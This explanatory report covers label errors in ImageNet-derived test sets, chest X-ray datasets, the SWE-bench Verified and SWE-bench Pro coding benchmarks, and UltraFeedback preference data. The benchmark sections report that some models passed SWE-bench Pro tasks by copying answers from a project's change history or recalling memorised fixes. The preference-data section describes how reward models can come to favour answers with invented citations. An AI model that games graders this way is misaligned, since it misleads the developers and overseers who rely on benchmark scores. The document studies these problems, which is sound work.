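Other test sets apply ImageNet's categories to new pictures. ImageNetV2 repeats the original collection process, ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings, and ObjectNet contains photographs of household objects taken for the dataset. Correcting the labels on ImageNet's validation images doesn't correct the labels in these sets. They can have the same kinds of problem, because someone still has to decide whether a new photograph shows a laptop or a notebook computer.

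Nobody has fully relabelled most of these sets, so Volkov and colleagues estimated their label errors using GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g. They took the images on which the two models agreed and counted how often the shared answer conflicted with the label. They then did the same for ImageNet's validation images with the corrected labels, using only the categories in each derived set.

| Test set | Shared answer conflicts with label (%) | Same for corrected ImageNet (%) | Ratio | Implied wrong labels, share of whole set (%) |
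|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 14.80 | 2.57 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 13.38 | 4.74 | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| CounterAnimal | 4.76 | 1.95 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| ImageNetV2 | 11.15 | 4.74 | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| ObjectNet | 8.96 | 5.30 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| ImageNet-R | 4.99 | 2.97 | 1.7 | 1.5 |

Volkov and colleagues conclude that the derived sets have 1.7 to 5.8 times ImageNet's error rate, though this is not a comparison with the 12% of old labels that were wrong. The baseline uses corrected labels, so it mainly measures how often both models make the same mistake. The last column gives the derived set's figure minus this baseline, which leaves the conflicts that wrong labels might explain.

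Volkov and colleagues call these counts lower bounds because the method can't find wrong labels on images where the models disagree. But that holds only if the two models give the same wrong answer equally often on both sets of images. This is doubtful for drawings, and more doubtful for ImageNet-A, whose creators chose photographs that an earlier model got wrong. If both models give the same wrong answer more often on hard pictures, some of the supposed label errors are actually model errors.

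### Hard images and wrong labels

When models score too well on a benchmark, developers often make a harder one by keeping only the examples that models fail. But a model can also fail an example because the label is wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) used ReImageNet to measure how many mislabeled examples this method selects.

Let π be the share of wrong labels in the original set, f the share of all images that the selection keeps, and c the share of wrongly labelled images that it keeps. The share of wrong labels in the new set is then

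θ = π × c / f.

Selecting images raises the label error rate whenever it keeps a larger share of the wrongly labelled images than of the correctly labelled ones. Guo tested 66 ImageNet-trained models on the validation images and kept the 1,892 images that every model got wrong. Among those with a clear verdict in ReImageNet, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of the whole set. The selection kept about 21% of the wrongly labelled images but only 1.6% of the correctly labelled ones.

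Only 11% of the selected images were the kind a developer would hope to find, showing a single, correctly labelled object that no model could identify. The effect was weaker with milder selection. The images that a single ResNet-50 misclassified had a 28% error rate. Each time the number of remaining images halved, the error rate rose by a factor of about 1.4.

ImageNet-Hard shows the effect in a published benchmark. Its creators kept images that the model CLIP misclassified in all 324 crops they tried. About half of its 10,980 images come from ImageNet's validation set, and Guo matched most of these to their originals. According to ReImageNet's labels, 32% of the matched images had no correct answer among those the benchmark accepts. The other half includes sketches and ObjectNet photographs. One person labelled a sample of these images without seeing the models' answers and found that the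 benchmark's labels were wrong for 41% of the sample.

ImageNet-A's labels were more accurate. Among the images they could judge, the same person found that 10% had wrong labels (interval 5% to 16%), which is no higher than for ImageNet as a whole. When Guo applied a similar selection rule to the validation images, 24% of the remaining labels were wrong. The difference may be because Guo's replay left out a step in which ImageNet-A's creators had people choose clear pictures of a single object. The 10% is compatible with the estimate of at least 5.8% from model agreement, but one annotator and 140 images are too few to establish the error rate.

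Correcting ImageNet-Hard changes scores less than its error rate might suggest. Guo tested 103 models on the ImageNet half. If both old and new labels count as correct, the best model's accuracy rises from 62.5% to 70.5%. If only the new labels count, and images with no valid label are excluded, it rises from 64.3% to 65.3%. Under this stricter rule, the model gains points where the old labels had marked its correct answers wrong, but loses nearly as many where it had matched a wrong label. Models in the top ten move by at most two places.

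A hard test set can also stay hard after checking. Guo took the validation images that at least 50 of the 66 models got wrong and kept the 444 that showed only the labelled category according to both ReaL and ReImageNet. Other models scored 44% on these images, compared with 22% on the set before the check.

### Chest X-rays with labels from software

Medical datasets have a similar problem, except that their labels come from written reports instead of search queries. Few hospitals can pay radiologists to label hundreds of thousands of X-rays, so researchers use software to extract the conditions mentioned in existing reports.

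ChestX-ray14, from the US National Institutes of Health, has 112,120 X-rays with labels of this kind. In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019), the radiologist Oakden-Rayner looked at 50 images for each finding and judged whether the finding was visible. The generous standard in the table accepts anything plausible, while the clinical one is closer to normal practice. The first column of figures gives the accuracy that the dataset's creators reported for the software, which they had tested on reports from another collection.

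| Finding | Creators' figure (%) | Confirmed, generous standard (%) | Confirmed, clinical standard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 100 | 70 | 52 |
| Partly collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis) | 99 | 80 | 50 |
| Fluid around the lung | 93 | 74 | 70 |
| Air around the lung (pneumothorax) | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Emphysema | not tested | 14 | 10 |

With 50 images per finding, most of these percentages could be off by more than ten points, and another radiologist would judge some images differently. The result for emphysema is too extreme for either problem to matter. Emphysema usually means a lung disease, but the software had not distinguished it from subcutaneous emphysema, air trapped under the skin, which 86% of the images showed.

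The good result for pneumothorax is also misleading. In 80% of the positive cases, the patient already had a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition, and often there was no other sign of pneumothorax. Among patients without a drain, only 60% of the labels were right. A model could score well by learning to recognise drains, and would then miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis. Testing it on other images from ChestX-ray14 would not reveal this problem.

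Another labelling program connects two datasets that look independent. Researchers at Stanford wrote the CheXpert labeller for their own 224,316 X-rays, and it also produced the labels for MIMIC-CXR, a set of 377,110 X-rays from a Boston hospital. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) shows a Boston X-ray that the software labelled as pneumonia, even though the written report said there was nothing to suggest pneumonia. If a model trained on the Stanford data does well on the Boston data, some of its success may come from errors shared by both sets of labels.

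Better software can fix mistakes of this kind. *Automated Labeling of German Chest X-Ray Radiology Reports using Deep Learning* (2023) compared a rule-based program with a neural network trained on manually labelled reports. The network was much better at detecting when a report ruled out a finding, with an F1 score of 0.89 against 0.51. An X-ray model for pneumothorax reached a c-statistic of 0.858 when trained on the rule-based labels and 0.939 when trained on the network's labels. Manual labels gave 0.934, so the network's labels were just as good for this purpose. *Effect of Radiology Report Labeler Quality on Deep Learning Models* (2021) also found that better labellers led to better image models on CheXpert, whose test labels come from radiologists who looked at the X-rays.

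Language models are now used to check labels too. *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (Yamagishi, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to compare existing labels with 24,434 reports from CT-RATE, a public set of chest CT scans. The model's labels matched 96.4% of the existing ones. Radiologists reviewed a general sample of 97 mismatches and favoured the model's label in 72.

Even a program that reads a radiology report perfectly can't recover what the report leaves out. A radiologist may write only "no change", or skip a finding that everyone treating the patient already knows about. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026), people labelled 650 X-rays from the images and, separately, from the reports. They marked fluid around the lung as present in 136 of the images but in only 92 or 93 of the reports, depending on who read them. Errors also occur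 in the other direction. *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (2019) counted 194 reports labelled abnormal, 20% of the total, where reviewers saw nothing abnormal in the image. The test labels for a model meant to read X-rays should therefore come from people who looked at the X-rays.

### Choices in relabelling

Anyone who relabels a dataset has to decide whether to keep its categories. Volkov and colleagues kept all 1,000 so that existing models could still be tested, but they rewrote names and definitions to fit the pictures and treated near-synonyms such as "laptop" and "notebook computer" as interchangeable. This is a sensible compromise for a benchmark, but the new definitions fit the validation images, and the training images sometimes differ. The "canoe" category has real canoes in the training set and only kayaks in the validation set, so a definition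 that suits one set will be wrong for much of the other. The case for changing the categories is stronger in medicine. A label that covers both a lung disease and air under the skin is of little use to a doctor, even if keeping it would preserve comparisons with older results.

The next choice is whether to correct the training set as well. ImageNet's training set is about 25 times as large as its validation set, and ReImageNet doesn't cover it. Correcting only the test set shows how well existing models do, but not how much better they could have been if trained on good labels. Beyer and colleagues tried an alternative that took less work. They used cross-validation to have a model predict the training labels, then dropped the roughly 10% of images where the prediction and the label differed.

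Training a ResNet-50 on the remaining images for the normal length of time raised its accuracy on the ReaL labels only slightly, from 82.5% to 82.8%. With ten times as much training, accuracy rose from 81.6% to 83.3%, which fits the idea that long training leads models to memorise wrong labels. But, as with confident learning, any error the filtering model has learned stays in the data. A team with a limited budget will usually do best to have people label the test set carefully and to label the training set with improved software, as in the X-ray studies.

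The hardest choice is how much to rely on models as annotators. Models sometimes give correct labels that people miss. In the study of 625 categories, Kisel and colleagues took images where GPT-4o's answer differed from their own careful relabelling and showed annotators both answers without saying where each came from. For about half of the single-label images, the annotators adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to theirs. They kept their own labels for the rest, so accepting the model's answers automatically would have introduced many errors.

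Showing annotators a model's predictions can also bias the new labels towards that model. ReImageNet's annotators saw OpenCLIP's predictions in the first pass and those of multimodal language models in the second, and the multimodal models then gained most from the new labels. Most of that gain is probably real, because the old labels clearly favoured models trained on them. But Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that the predictions may have influenced the annotators even without a model's name attached.

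Researchers can check whether model suggestions have biased the labels at fairly low cost, by having annotators label a few hundred random images without suggestions and scoring every model on both the assisted and unassisted labels for those images. The suggestions have biased the labels if the models that supplied them, or close relatives of those models, do better on the assisted labels by a wider margin than the other models do. Taking suggestions from several unrelated models, and including the old label among them without marking it, should reduce the bias. Annotators also need to be able to add their own labels, because these measures won't help with an object that none of the models recognises.

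## Repairing or retiring a benchmark: SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench and its successors test whether AI agents can fix and extend software. They grade the agents' work with small programs, and mistakes in those programs are harder to spot than mistakes in ImageNet's labels, which anyone can compare with the pictures. In 2026 OpenAI audited two of these benchmarks. It abandoned SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew that recommendation.

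### How a past code change becomes a task

On GitHub, users report bugs in "issues". A programmer then submits a fix, usually with tests, which are short programs that check the new code. SWE-bench contains 2,294 such cases from 12 Python projects. In each case, an agent receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to edit the code without seeing the tests. The agent succeeds if its edited code passes both the tests that failed before the original fix and the tests that passed both before and after it, which check that nothing else has broken.

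Many of these tasks were unfair. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes one in which a user complained that a setting in a software library had no effect. The test required a warning message with exact wording that the programmers had agreed on only while discussing the fix. OpenAI had 93 developers review 1,699 tasks, three to a task, and rejected the 68.3% in which at least one reviewer saw a serious problem. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the remaining tasks. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on them, compared with 16% on the original benchmark. The new set had a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty.

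AI companies soon quoted Verified scores in most major release announcements, and outsiders used them to compare models. OpenAI also made the benchmark one of several indicators in its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to track dangerous capabilities. An AI that can do software engineering on its own might also be able to act autonomously in other ways. Tests that reject correct work are therefore a safety problem, because they make a model look less capable than it is.

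### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were responsible, OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they reported. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published on 23 February, reports that at least 59.4% of these tasks had serious flaws.

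In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow and accepted only one way of writing the solution. For example, one test imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a correct fix with a different function name fails. In 18.8%, the tests were too broad and checked things the issue hadn't asked for. For example, one fix had dealt with three separate bugs, but the task described only the last. Another 5.1% had other problems.

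The audit found 82 flawed tasks, which is 59.4% of the tasks audited and 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. It covered only 27.6% of the benchmark, and OpenAI had picked those tasks because a model kept failing them, so they were more likely than the rest to be flawed.

That figure is a minimum, because the audit left out the other 362 tasks. o3 reliably passed those, so their tests evidently accept at least some reasonable solutions. But they may also accept wrong ones, which an audit of failures would miss. *UTBoost* (2025) found 169 wrong patches (proposed code changes) that had passed Verified's tests. *SWE-ABS* (2026) introduced more demanding tests, which rejected 19.8% of the patches that had previously passed (2,184 of 11,041).

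### Solutions in the training data

If no model could pass the 82 flawed tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. However, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Those tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score had risen in six months.

One of them required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue didn't ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django, the software involved, had added this parameter around version 4.1, so its training data had evidently included the release notes. A test that requires unstated details therefore favours a model trained on the original solution over one that works only from the issue, much as wrong image labels favour models that have learned the same mistakes.

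OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task, for 15 turns each. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks, and Gemini did so from a task's identification number alone. GPT-5 could see the solutions and might have given them away, so a second model checked the strongest cases for hints. The audit does not include a count of the tasks each model remembered, so it cannot be used to calculate how many points memory added to a score.

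### The recommendation of SWE-bench Pro and its withdrawal

OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had released in September 2025. It has 1,865 tasks, 731 of them public (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025, *SWE-Bench Pro*). The public tasks come from projects with "copyleft" licences such as the GPL, which allow commercial use but require anyone who distributes software based on the code to release it under the same licence. Scale AI expected this to discourage companies from training on the code. People also rewrote each task's description and added a list of requirements and any function names the tests relied on. When OpenAI questioned models about these tasks, it found fewer signs of memorisation, and no model could reproduce a complete fix.

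The day after the recommendation, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported an audit of 100 random tasks, done with help from Claude. Many tests barely checked the feature they were meant to test. In one project, programmers had mistakenly made the operator "is not one of" do the same as "is one of", and the benchmark had copied tests from before they noticed, so an agent that got the operator right would fail. A commenter later described an audit of the whole set that found 15 to 24% of tasks unsolvable, and added that the maintainers had not replied to a report of the problem.

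The second audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, came out between mid-June and November 2026. The earlier limit comes from The Decoder's news report *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, which mentions mid-June events as past. The later limit comes from *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, a November 2026 paper that cites the audit.

OpenAI first used an automated filter to compare the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks, and it flagged 286. The flagged tasks then went through two separate reviews. In the first, AI agents ran the tests and searched each project's code to see whether a programmer could have inferred the missing details. After several repeats, a researcher made the final decision and classed 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of the 731). In the second, five engineers judged each task before looking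 at the software's analysis, and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken.

The audit describes four kinds of flaw:

- overly strict tests, which require details of the code that the instructions don't specify
- underspecified instructions, which omit something the tests require and an agent couldn't reasonably infer
- low-coverage tests, which let incomplete solutions pass
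- misleading instructions, such as a task that asked for one space when the test expected two

Most of the disagreement between the two reviews concerns low-coverage tests. The agent review found these to be the main problem in 30 tasks (4.1% of the benchmark), and the engineers in 69 (9.4%). Excluding those tasks, the two reviews found similar numbers of tasks that are unfair to a correct solution, with 170 (23%) in the agent review and 180 (25%) in the engineers' review. The real share of unfair tasks could be higher, since neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter hadn't flagged.

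### How models passed broken tasks

According to the second audit, the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that scores 80.3% fails 144 tasks. If 30% of the tasks, or 219, are broken, the model must have passed at least 75 of the broken ones, about a third. The minimum is 56 of 200 using the agents' count of broken tasks and 105 of 249 using the engineers' count.

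These minimums assume that the model solved every sound task. If it failed a tenth of them, it passed about 126 broken tasks, or 58%.

Weak tests explain only some of these passes. Even if the model passed every task whose main flaw was low test coverage, at least 26 of its passes by the agents' count, and 36 by the engineers', were on tasks with overly strict tests or with incomplete or misleading instructions.

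Some models may have remembered the solution, and others looked it up. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June because some models had copied the answer from the project's record of past changes. A model can also pass a strict test without having seen the solution. If the tests expect a function name that follows the project's usual style, an agent that reads the surrounding code may well choose it, so a "broken" task can be unfair but still solvable. The published figures don't show how many passes each explanation accounts for.

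The calculation also depends on the score used. The highest score on Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard is 61.5%, from a different set of models and agent software. The top system therefore failed 38.5% of tasks, which could include every broken one. The leaderboard page doesn't mention OpenAI's audit, though Deng and colleagues acknowledged from the start that a correct solution might fail the tests.

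### What repair costs

Repairing a benchmark takes the least work when only the tests change, because the new tests can grade patches that agents have already written. *UTBoost* regraded Verified's leaderboard with new tests, and 11 of 45 rankings changed. The top two agents fell from 55% and 54.2% to a tie at 53.6%. With the tests from *SWE-ABS*, the leading agent dropped to fifth. But new tests can also be flawed. *SWE-ABS* had to correct its tests for 53 tasks because they were too closely tied to particular solutions.

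Dropping broken tasks also takes little work if someone has kept the result for each task, because they can recalculate old and new scores on the same remaining tasks. The scores become less precise, though. Removing the 249 tasks the engineers flagged leaves 482 of 731, which widens the 95% interval around a score of 80% from about ±2.9 points to ±3.6.

Changing the instructions takes more work because every model has to be run again. An agent might have written a different patch if it had known about a missing requirement, so its old patch is no longer a fair test. Often nobody reruns the older models. When Epoch AI, a research group, upgraded its agent software and raised its token limits in February 2026, scores improved significantly although the tasks were the same. Epoch AI re-evaluated only key models, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, and the default graph there now leaves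 out the earlier results.

The instructions can greatly affect scores. Deng and colleagues tested two models on SWE-bench Pro with and without the added requirements and function names. GPT-5 scored 25.9% with them and 8.4% without, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% and 8.2%. The researchers attribute the difference to tests that reject valid alternative solutions. The additions probably also help by telling the agent part of what to build, and according to the LessWrong post, they often go far beyond what the tests check. Fuller instructions therefore make a benchmark fairer, but it then measures how well an agent follows a specification more than how well it works out what a vague bug report requires.

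SWE-bench Pro now has at least two repaired versions. SWE-Bench Pro Verified revised 102 of 119 tasks with publicly reported problems, according to *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks (66%), leaving 642. That share is about twice OpenAI's estimate, so it probably includes tasks with milder defects. As with ImageNet's competing sets of labels, scores on the two versions aren't interchangeable.

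Many attempted repairs also fail. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a similar collection that developers use for training. It classified 1,091 of them (48%) as unfair, counting a task only if its tests rejected an actual alternative fix. The researchers tried to repair such tasks, usually by stating the missing requirement without giving away the solution, but only 184 of 588 attempts passed a second audit. An agent trained on the unfair tasks gets no reward for some of its correct work.

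### Replacement and retirement

Fixing a benchmark's tests doesn't remove the solutions a model has already memorized, so a contaminated benchmark eventually needs new tasks. Scores on the new tasks then can't be compared directly with earlier ones. When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro in its coding index with DeepSWE, a benchmark from the company Datacurve, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points on the index and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8. The index averages three tests. If they had equal weight then, as they do now, the same agent must have scored about 33 points higher on DeepSWE than on SWE-bench Pro.

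According to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, DeepSWE lasted only until October, when a benchmark called FrontierCode replaced it, and a new version of FrontierCode followed in November. An index score from May can't show how much agents have improved since then unless someone runs the old agents on the new tasks. Other users face the same problem, including the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that the center had moved its public dashboard from Verified to Pro to get a clearer signal of advanced coding ability.

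OpenAI chose retirement in both cases, the second time without naming a replacement. Retirement leaves a gap in the record, and in the Preparedness Framework it means relying more on other indicators. Others can still quote the old scores. For a safety decision, though, retirement is probably right once the errors are larger than the margin that matters. If a model scores five points below a level that would trigger extra safeguards, a benchmark with 30% broken tasks can't show that the model is actually below that level. The same benchmark may still be good enough for a rough comparison between a weak model and a strong one.

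### Why a similar replacement repeats the flaws

SWE-bench Pro used different projects, more programming languages and larger changes than Verified, but both drew their tasks from programmers' everyday work. Programmers write issues for colleagues who know the project and can ask questions. They write tests to check one particular fix, usually with that fix in front of them, and have no reason to allow for other solutions. Screening can remove some of the resulting mismatches between issues and tests, but Verified's reviewers discarded more than two-thirds of the tasks they saw and still missed at least 82 flawed ones.

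OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tasks specifically for testing models. DeepSWE's tasks were newly written for this purpose, and Datacurve says its own audit of SWE-bench Pro found that the tests produced 8% false positives and 25% false negatives. Datacurve has an interest in that comparison, and *TestJack* (2026) found underspecified instructions in 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks (25.7%). This figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's 30%, because ambiguous instructions don't distort the score if the tests accept every reasonable reading. In one DeepSWE example, the official tests checked only a case where both readings gave the same result.

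FrontierCode departs further from the original method. The version in Artificial Analysis's index has 132 private tasks and grades changes on whether a project's maintainer would accept them, with a language model applying part of the marking scheme. This should be fairer to unusual solutions, but every agent's score now depends partly on the same model, so any systematic error in its judgments will affect the whole ranking.

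## Correcting the preference data used to train language models

Developers use judgments of answers to train language models as well as to grade them. A preference dataset contains prompts, two or more answers to each, and labels recording which answer a person or another model judged better. These labels are expensive to collect, so many open models learn from the same few public datasets, and a mistake in one dataset can affect the behaviour of every model trained on it.

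### How labels shape a model

The usual way to learn from such labels is the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical formula for paired comparisons such as chess games. Each answer has a score r, called its reward, and the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. A gap of 2.20 gives 90%, because ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. A reward model is a language model that outputs a reward instead of text. Developers adjust it until the formula gives the labels in the dataset as high a probability as possible. They then use reinforcement learning to train another language model to write answers that earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with.

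Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, needs no separate reward model. It calculates the reward from the language model's own probabilities:

r = β × ln(probability of the answer in the trained model / its probability in the starting model).

Training puts this reward into the Bradley–Terry formula and raises the probability of each chosen answer relative to the rejected one. A larger β keeps the model closer to where it started. After correcting a dataset, developers have to repeat the DPO training. If they use reinforcement learning, they have to train a new reward model and then repeat the reinforcement learning.

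If 20% of the labels flip at random, a 90% preference appears as 74%, as in the earlier example of disease labels, and the reward gap shrinks from 2.20 to ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.05. If DPO starts from a model that gives both answers the same probability, and β is 0.5, correct labels would make the better answer 81 times as likely as the worse one, while the noisy labels make it about 8 times as likely. The better answer still ranks higher, but strong preferences shrink the most. With 20% of labels flipped, no answer can appear to win more than 80% of the time, so no reward gap can exceed 1.39, even if everyone agrees that one of the answers is dangerous.

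A systematic error in preference data can rank some worse answers above better ones, and training then makes those worse answers more common. Suppose annotators tend to prefer answers with impressive citations, including invented ones, and 1% of a model's answers contain an invented citation. A reward model that learns this preference may give those answers its highest rewards. Only about 2% of ordinary test pairs include such an answer, so the reward model's accuracy hardly suffers. But developers sometimes generate several answers and keep the one with the highest reward. With 16 answers per prompt, about 15% of the kept answers would contain an invented citation, and with 100 answers, about 63% would.

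Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. If answers with invented citations score 2 points higher than all others, and the penalty for moving away from the starting model has a weight of 0.5, the share of answers with invented citations rises from 1% to about 36% in a fully trained model.

### The wrong scores in UltraFeedback

UltraFeedback is a public preference dataset with about 64,000 prompts. For each prompt, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (*ULTRAFEEDBACK*, 2023) collected four answers from a pool of 17 models and had GPT-4 judge them in two ways. GPT-4 rated the four answers together, giving each a score from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It also critiqued each answer individually and gave it an overall score out of 10.

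DPO needs pairs of answers instead of scores, so a team at Hugging Face converted the overall scores into pairs, as *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one, and one of the other three, picked at random, became the rejected one. The team used these pairs to train Zephyr-7B-beta, a small chat model. *Zephyr* (2023) emphasises that the method needs no human annotation and takes only hours on 16 graphics processors.

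Argilla, a data-annotation software company, found the problem by sorting the chosen answers by score and reading the highest-scoring ones. According to Argilla's *Model Card for Notus 7B v1*, some answers had a score of 10 even though GPT-4's critique of them was highly negative. Argilla first identified hundreds of cases and later put the number at about 2,000. No answer can score higher than 10, so most of these bad answers probably became the chosen ones. If each case belongs to a different prompt, the error affected about 3% of the pairs.

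Argilla reported the bug and told the Hugging Face team. While working on a repair of the overall scores, it built new pairs from the average of the four ratings, which the bug had not affected. It then trained a model called Notus on the new pairs with Zephyr's recipe and starting model. Notus came out on 1 December 2023, according to Ollama, which distributes open models. Since Argilla changed only the preference data, the results are a rare direct comparison:

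| Test | What it measures | Zephyr | Notus |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | how often a model judge prefers the answer to an older model's (%) | 90.60 | 91.42 |
| MT-Bench | a model judge's score for conversations, out of 10 | 7.34 | 7.30 |
| GSM8K | mathematics word problems (%) | 12.74 | 15.16 |
| MMLU | general knowledge (%) | 61.07 | 63.03 |
| DROP | reading comprehension | 9.66 | 8.91 |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions (%) | 57.45 | 54.37 |

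The differences are small. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a score of 91% has a standard error of about one point, which is larger than the difference between the models. The gain on GSM8K is less than two standard errors. Two training runs on identical data can also produce somewhat different models.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bug. The new rule changed the chosen answer for about half of the prompts, or roughly 32,000, while the bug had affected about 2,000. Most of the changes came from replacing one reasonable definition of the best answer with another, and some may have come from ties. Testing the correction alone would require building pairs from the overall scores after repairing only the faulty 10s. Argilla called it an open question whether the repaired scores or the averages would work better.

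The experiments by Cui and colleagues offer a little more evidence. They trained one reward model on the overall scores and another on the averaged ratings, adding three other public datasets to both. Across four sets of human preferences, the first model chose the answer people preferred 69.9% of the time on average, and the second 71.0%. Most of the difference came from WebGPT, where the figures were 62.0% and 65.2%. WebGPT was the only test without a matching dataset in the training mix. Cui and colleagues suggest that separate ratings are more precise, or that GPT-4 judged more consistently when given all four answers at once. The faulty 10s could also explain the difference.

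### TruthfulQA and the later versions

Besides its wrong labels, UltraFeedback included every question from TruthfulQA, which many developers use as a test. Cui and colleagues had searched for overlaps with a few other test sets, removed 48 prompts, and advised users to check for other overlaps. By the time researchers at the Allen Institute for AI pointed out the TruthfulQA questions, Zephyr and Notus had both been trained on them, so neither model's TruthfulQA score is reliable and the 3-point difference between the scores means little.

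Argilla released two further versions. The table compares them with the earlier ones.

| Version | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Affected by the wrong 10s | Contains TruthfulQA questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's pairs (Zephyr) | highest overall score | one of the others at random | yes | yes |
| Argilla's first version (Notus) | highest average rating | one of the others at random | no | yes |
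| Argilla's second version | highest average rating | one of the others at random | no | no |
| Argilla's third version | highest average rating | each of the others in turn | no | no |

People call both Hugging Face's pairs and Argilla's "UltraFeedback binarized", so the name doesn't identify the labels. As with the derived face datasets, a user has to look up the exact copy. The bug's incorrect 10s don't affect Stanford AIMS Lab's *UltraFeedback* page, part of a database of model evaluations, because it uses only the ratings from 1 to 5.

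Researchers still use the original pairs for comparison. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) generated new answers to the same prompts and tested several ways of choosing pairs from them. Training a model with DPO on the original pairs raised its average benchmark score by 0.036, while training on randomly chosen new pairs raised it by 0.046. If that holds more widely, a developer with an old preference dataset may gain more from collecting new answers than from correcting the labels on the old ones.

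### One label for several values

Even when the ratings are correct, someone has to decide how to combine them. Suppose answer A gets 5 for helpfulness, honesty and instruction-following but 3 for truthfulness, while answer B gets 4 for the first three and 5 for truthfulness. A's average is 4.5 and B's is 4.25, so A becomes the chosen answer. If truthfulness counts double, A's average drops to 4.2 and B's rises to 4.4, so B is chosen instead. A model trained on the pair learns to prefer whichever answer the weighting selected, but the label doesn't record the weighting.

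Safety is not one of UltraFeedback's four ratings. *Helpful or Safe?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, rescored 500 random pairs from the dataset with three reward models. Two general-purpose models matched the dataset's choice on 73.0% and 74.6% of the pairs. The third, which scored only safety, matched it on 45.2%, slightly below the 50% expected by chance (p = 0.033). The paper concludes that the labels reflect a particular trade-off between helpfulness and safety rather than a universal idea of quality.

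The conclusion is plausible, but this test is weak evidence for it. The 95% interval around 45.2% runs from about 41% to just under 50%. Cui and colleagues didn't deliberately include conversations about safety, so in most pairs both answers are probably harmless, and the safety score may reflect little more than style. Prompts where the most helpful answer is dangerous would make a more informative test. Still, a developer can't get a cautious model by averaging UltraFeedback's ratings differently, and would need new labels for safety.

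### Wrong labels in tests of reward models

Preference data are also used to evaluate reward models. Developers compare reward models by testing whether each one gives the higher reward to the answer that a benchmark marks as better. Errors in the benchmark's labels can lead developers to choose a worse reward model and, as a result, train a worse language model.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) looked for such errors by testing 114 models, six of them dedicated reward models, on 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks contain preferences: RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. The others are GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and multiple-choice versions of MATH (competition problems) and GSM8K.

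Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it estimates the ability of students and the properties of exam questions at the same time. Land and Bikel used a version with four parameters for each item:

P(model matches the key) = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^−a(θ − b)).

θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates weaker models from stronger ones. For a normal item, c is the chance that a very weak model matches the key, for example by guessing, and d is the chance that a very strong one does. On a fair question, d should be close to 1. If the key is wrong, stronger models should match it less often.

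The analysis has three steps:

1. Remove items that can't help, mainly those on which every language model gave the same answer.
2. Estimate each model's ability from the 16,300 items on which better models generally did better, so that suspicious keys have little influence on the estimates.
3. Keep those abilities fixed and fit every item twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0. If d = 0 explains the answers better, flag the item.

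In a hypothetical example, 100 models answer an item with two possible answers. Half of the 50 weaker models match the key, but only 10% of the 50 stronger ones do. If a curve can't fall as ability rises, its best fit is about a 30% chance of matching the key for every model, which gives an average log-likelihood of −0.61 per model. A falling curve can fit both groups, which gives −0.51. The item's score is the difference, 0.10. Land and Bikel report scores of 0.125 and 0.158 for two real items with faulty labels.

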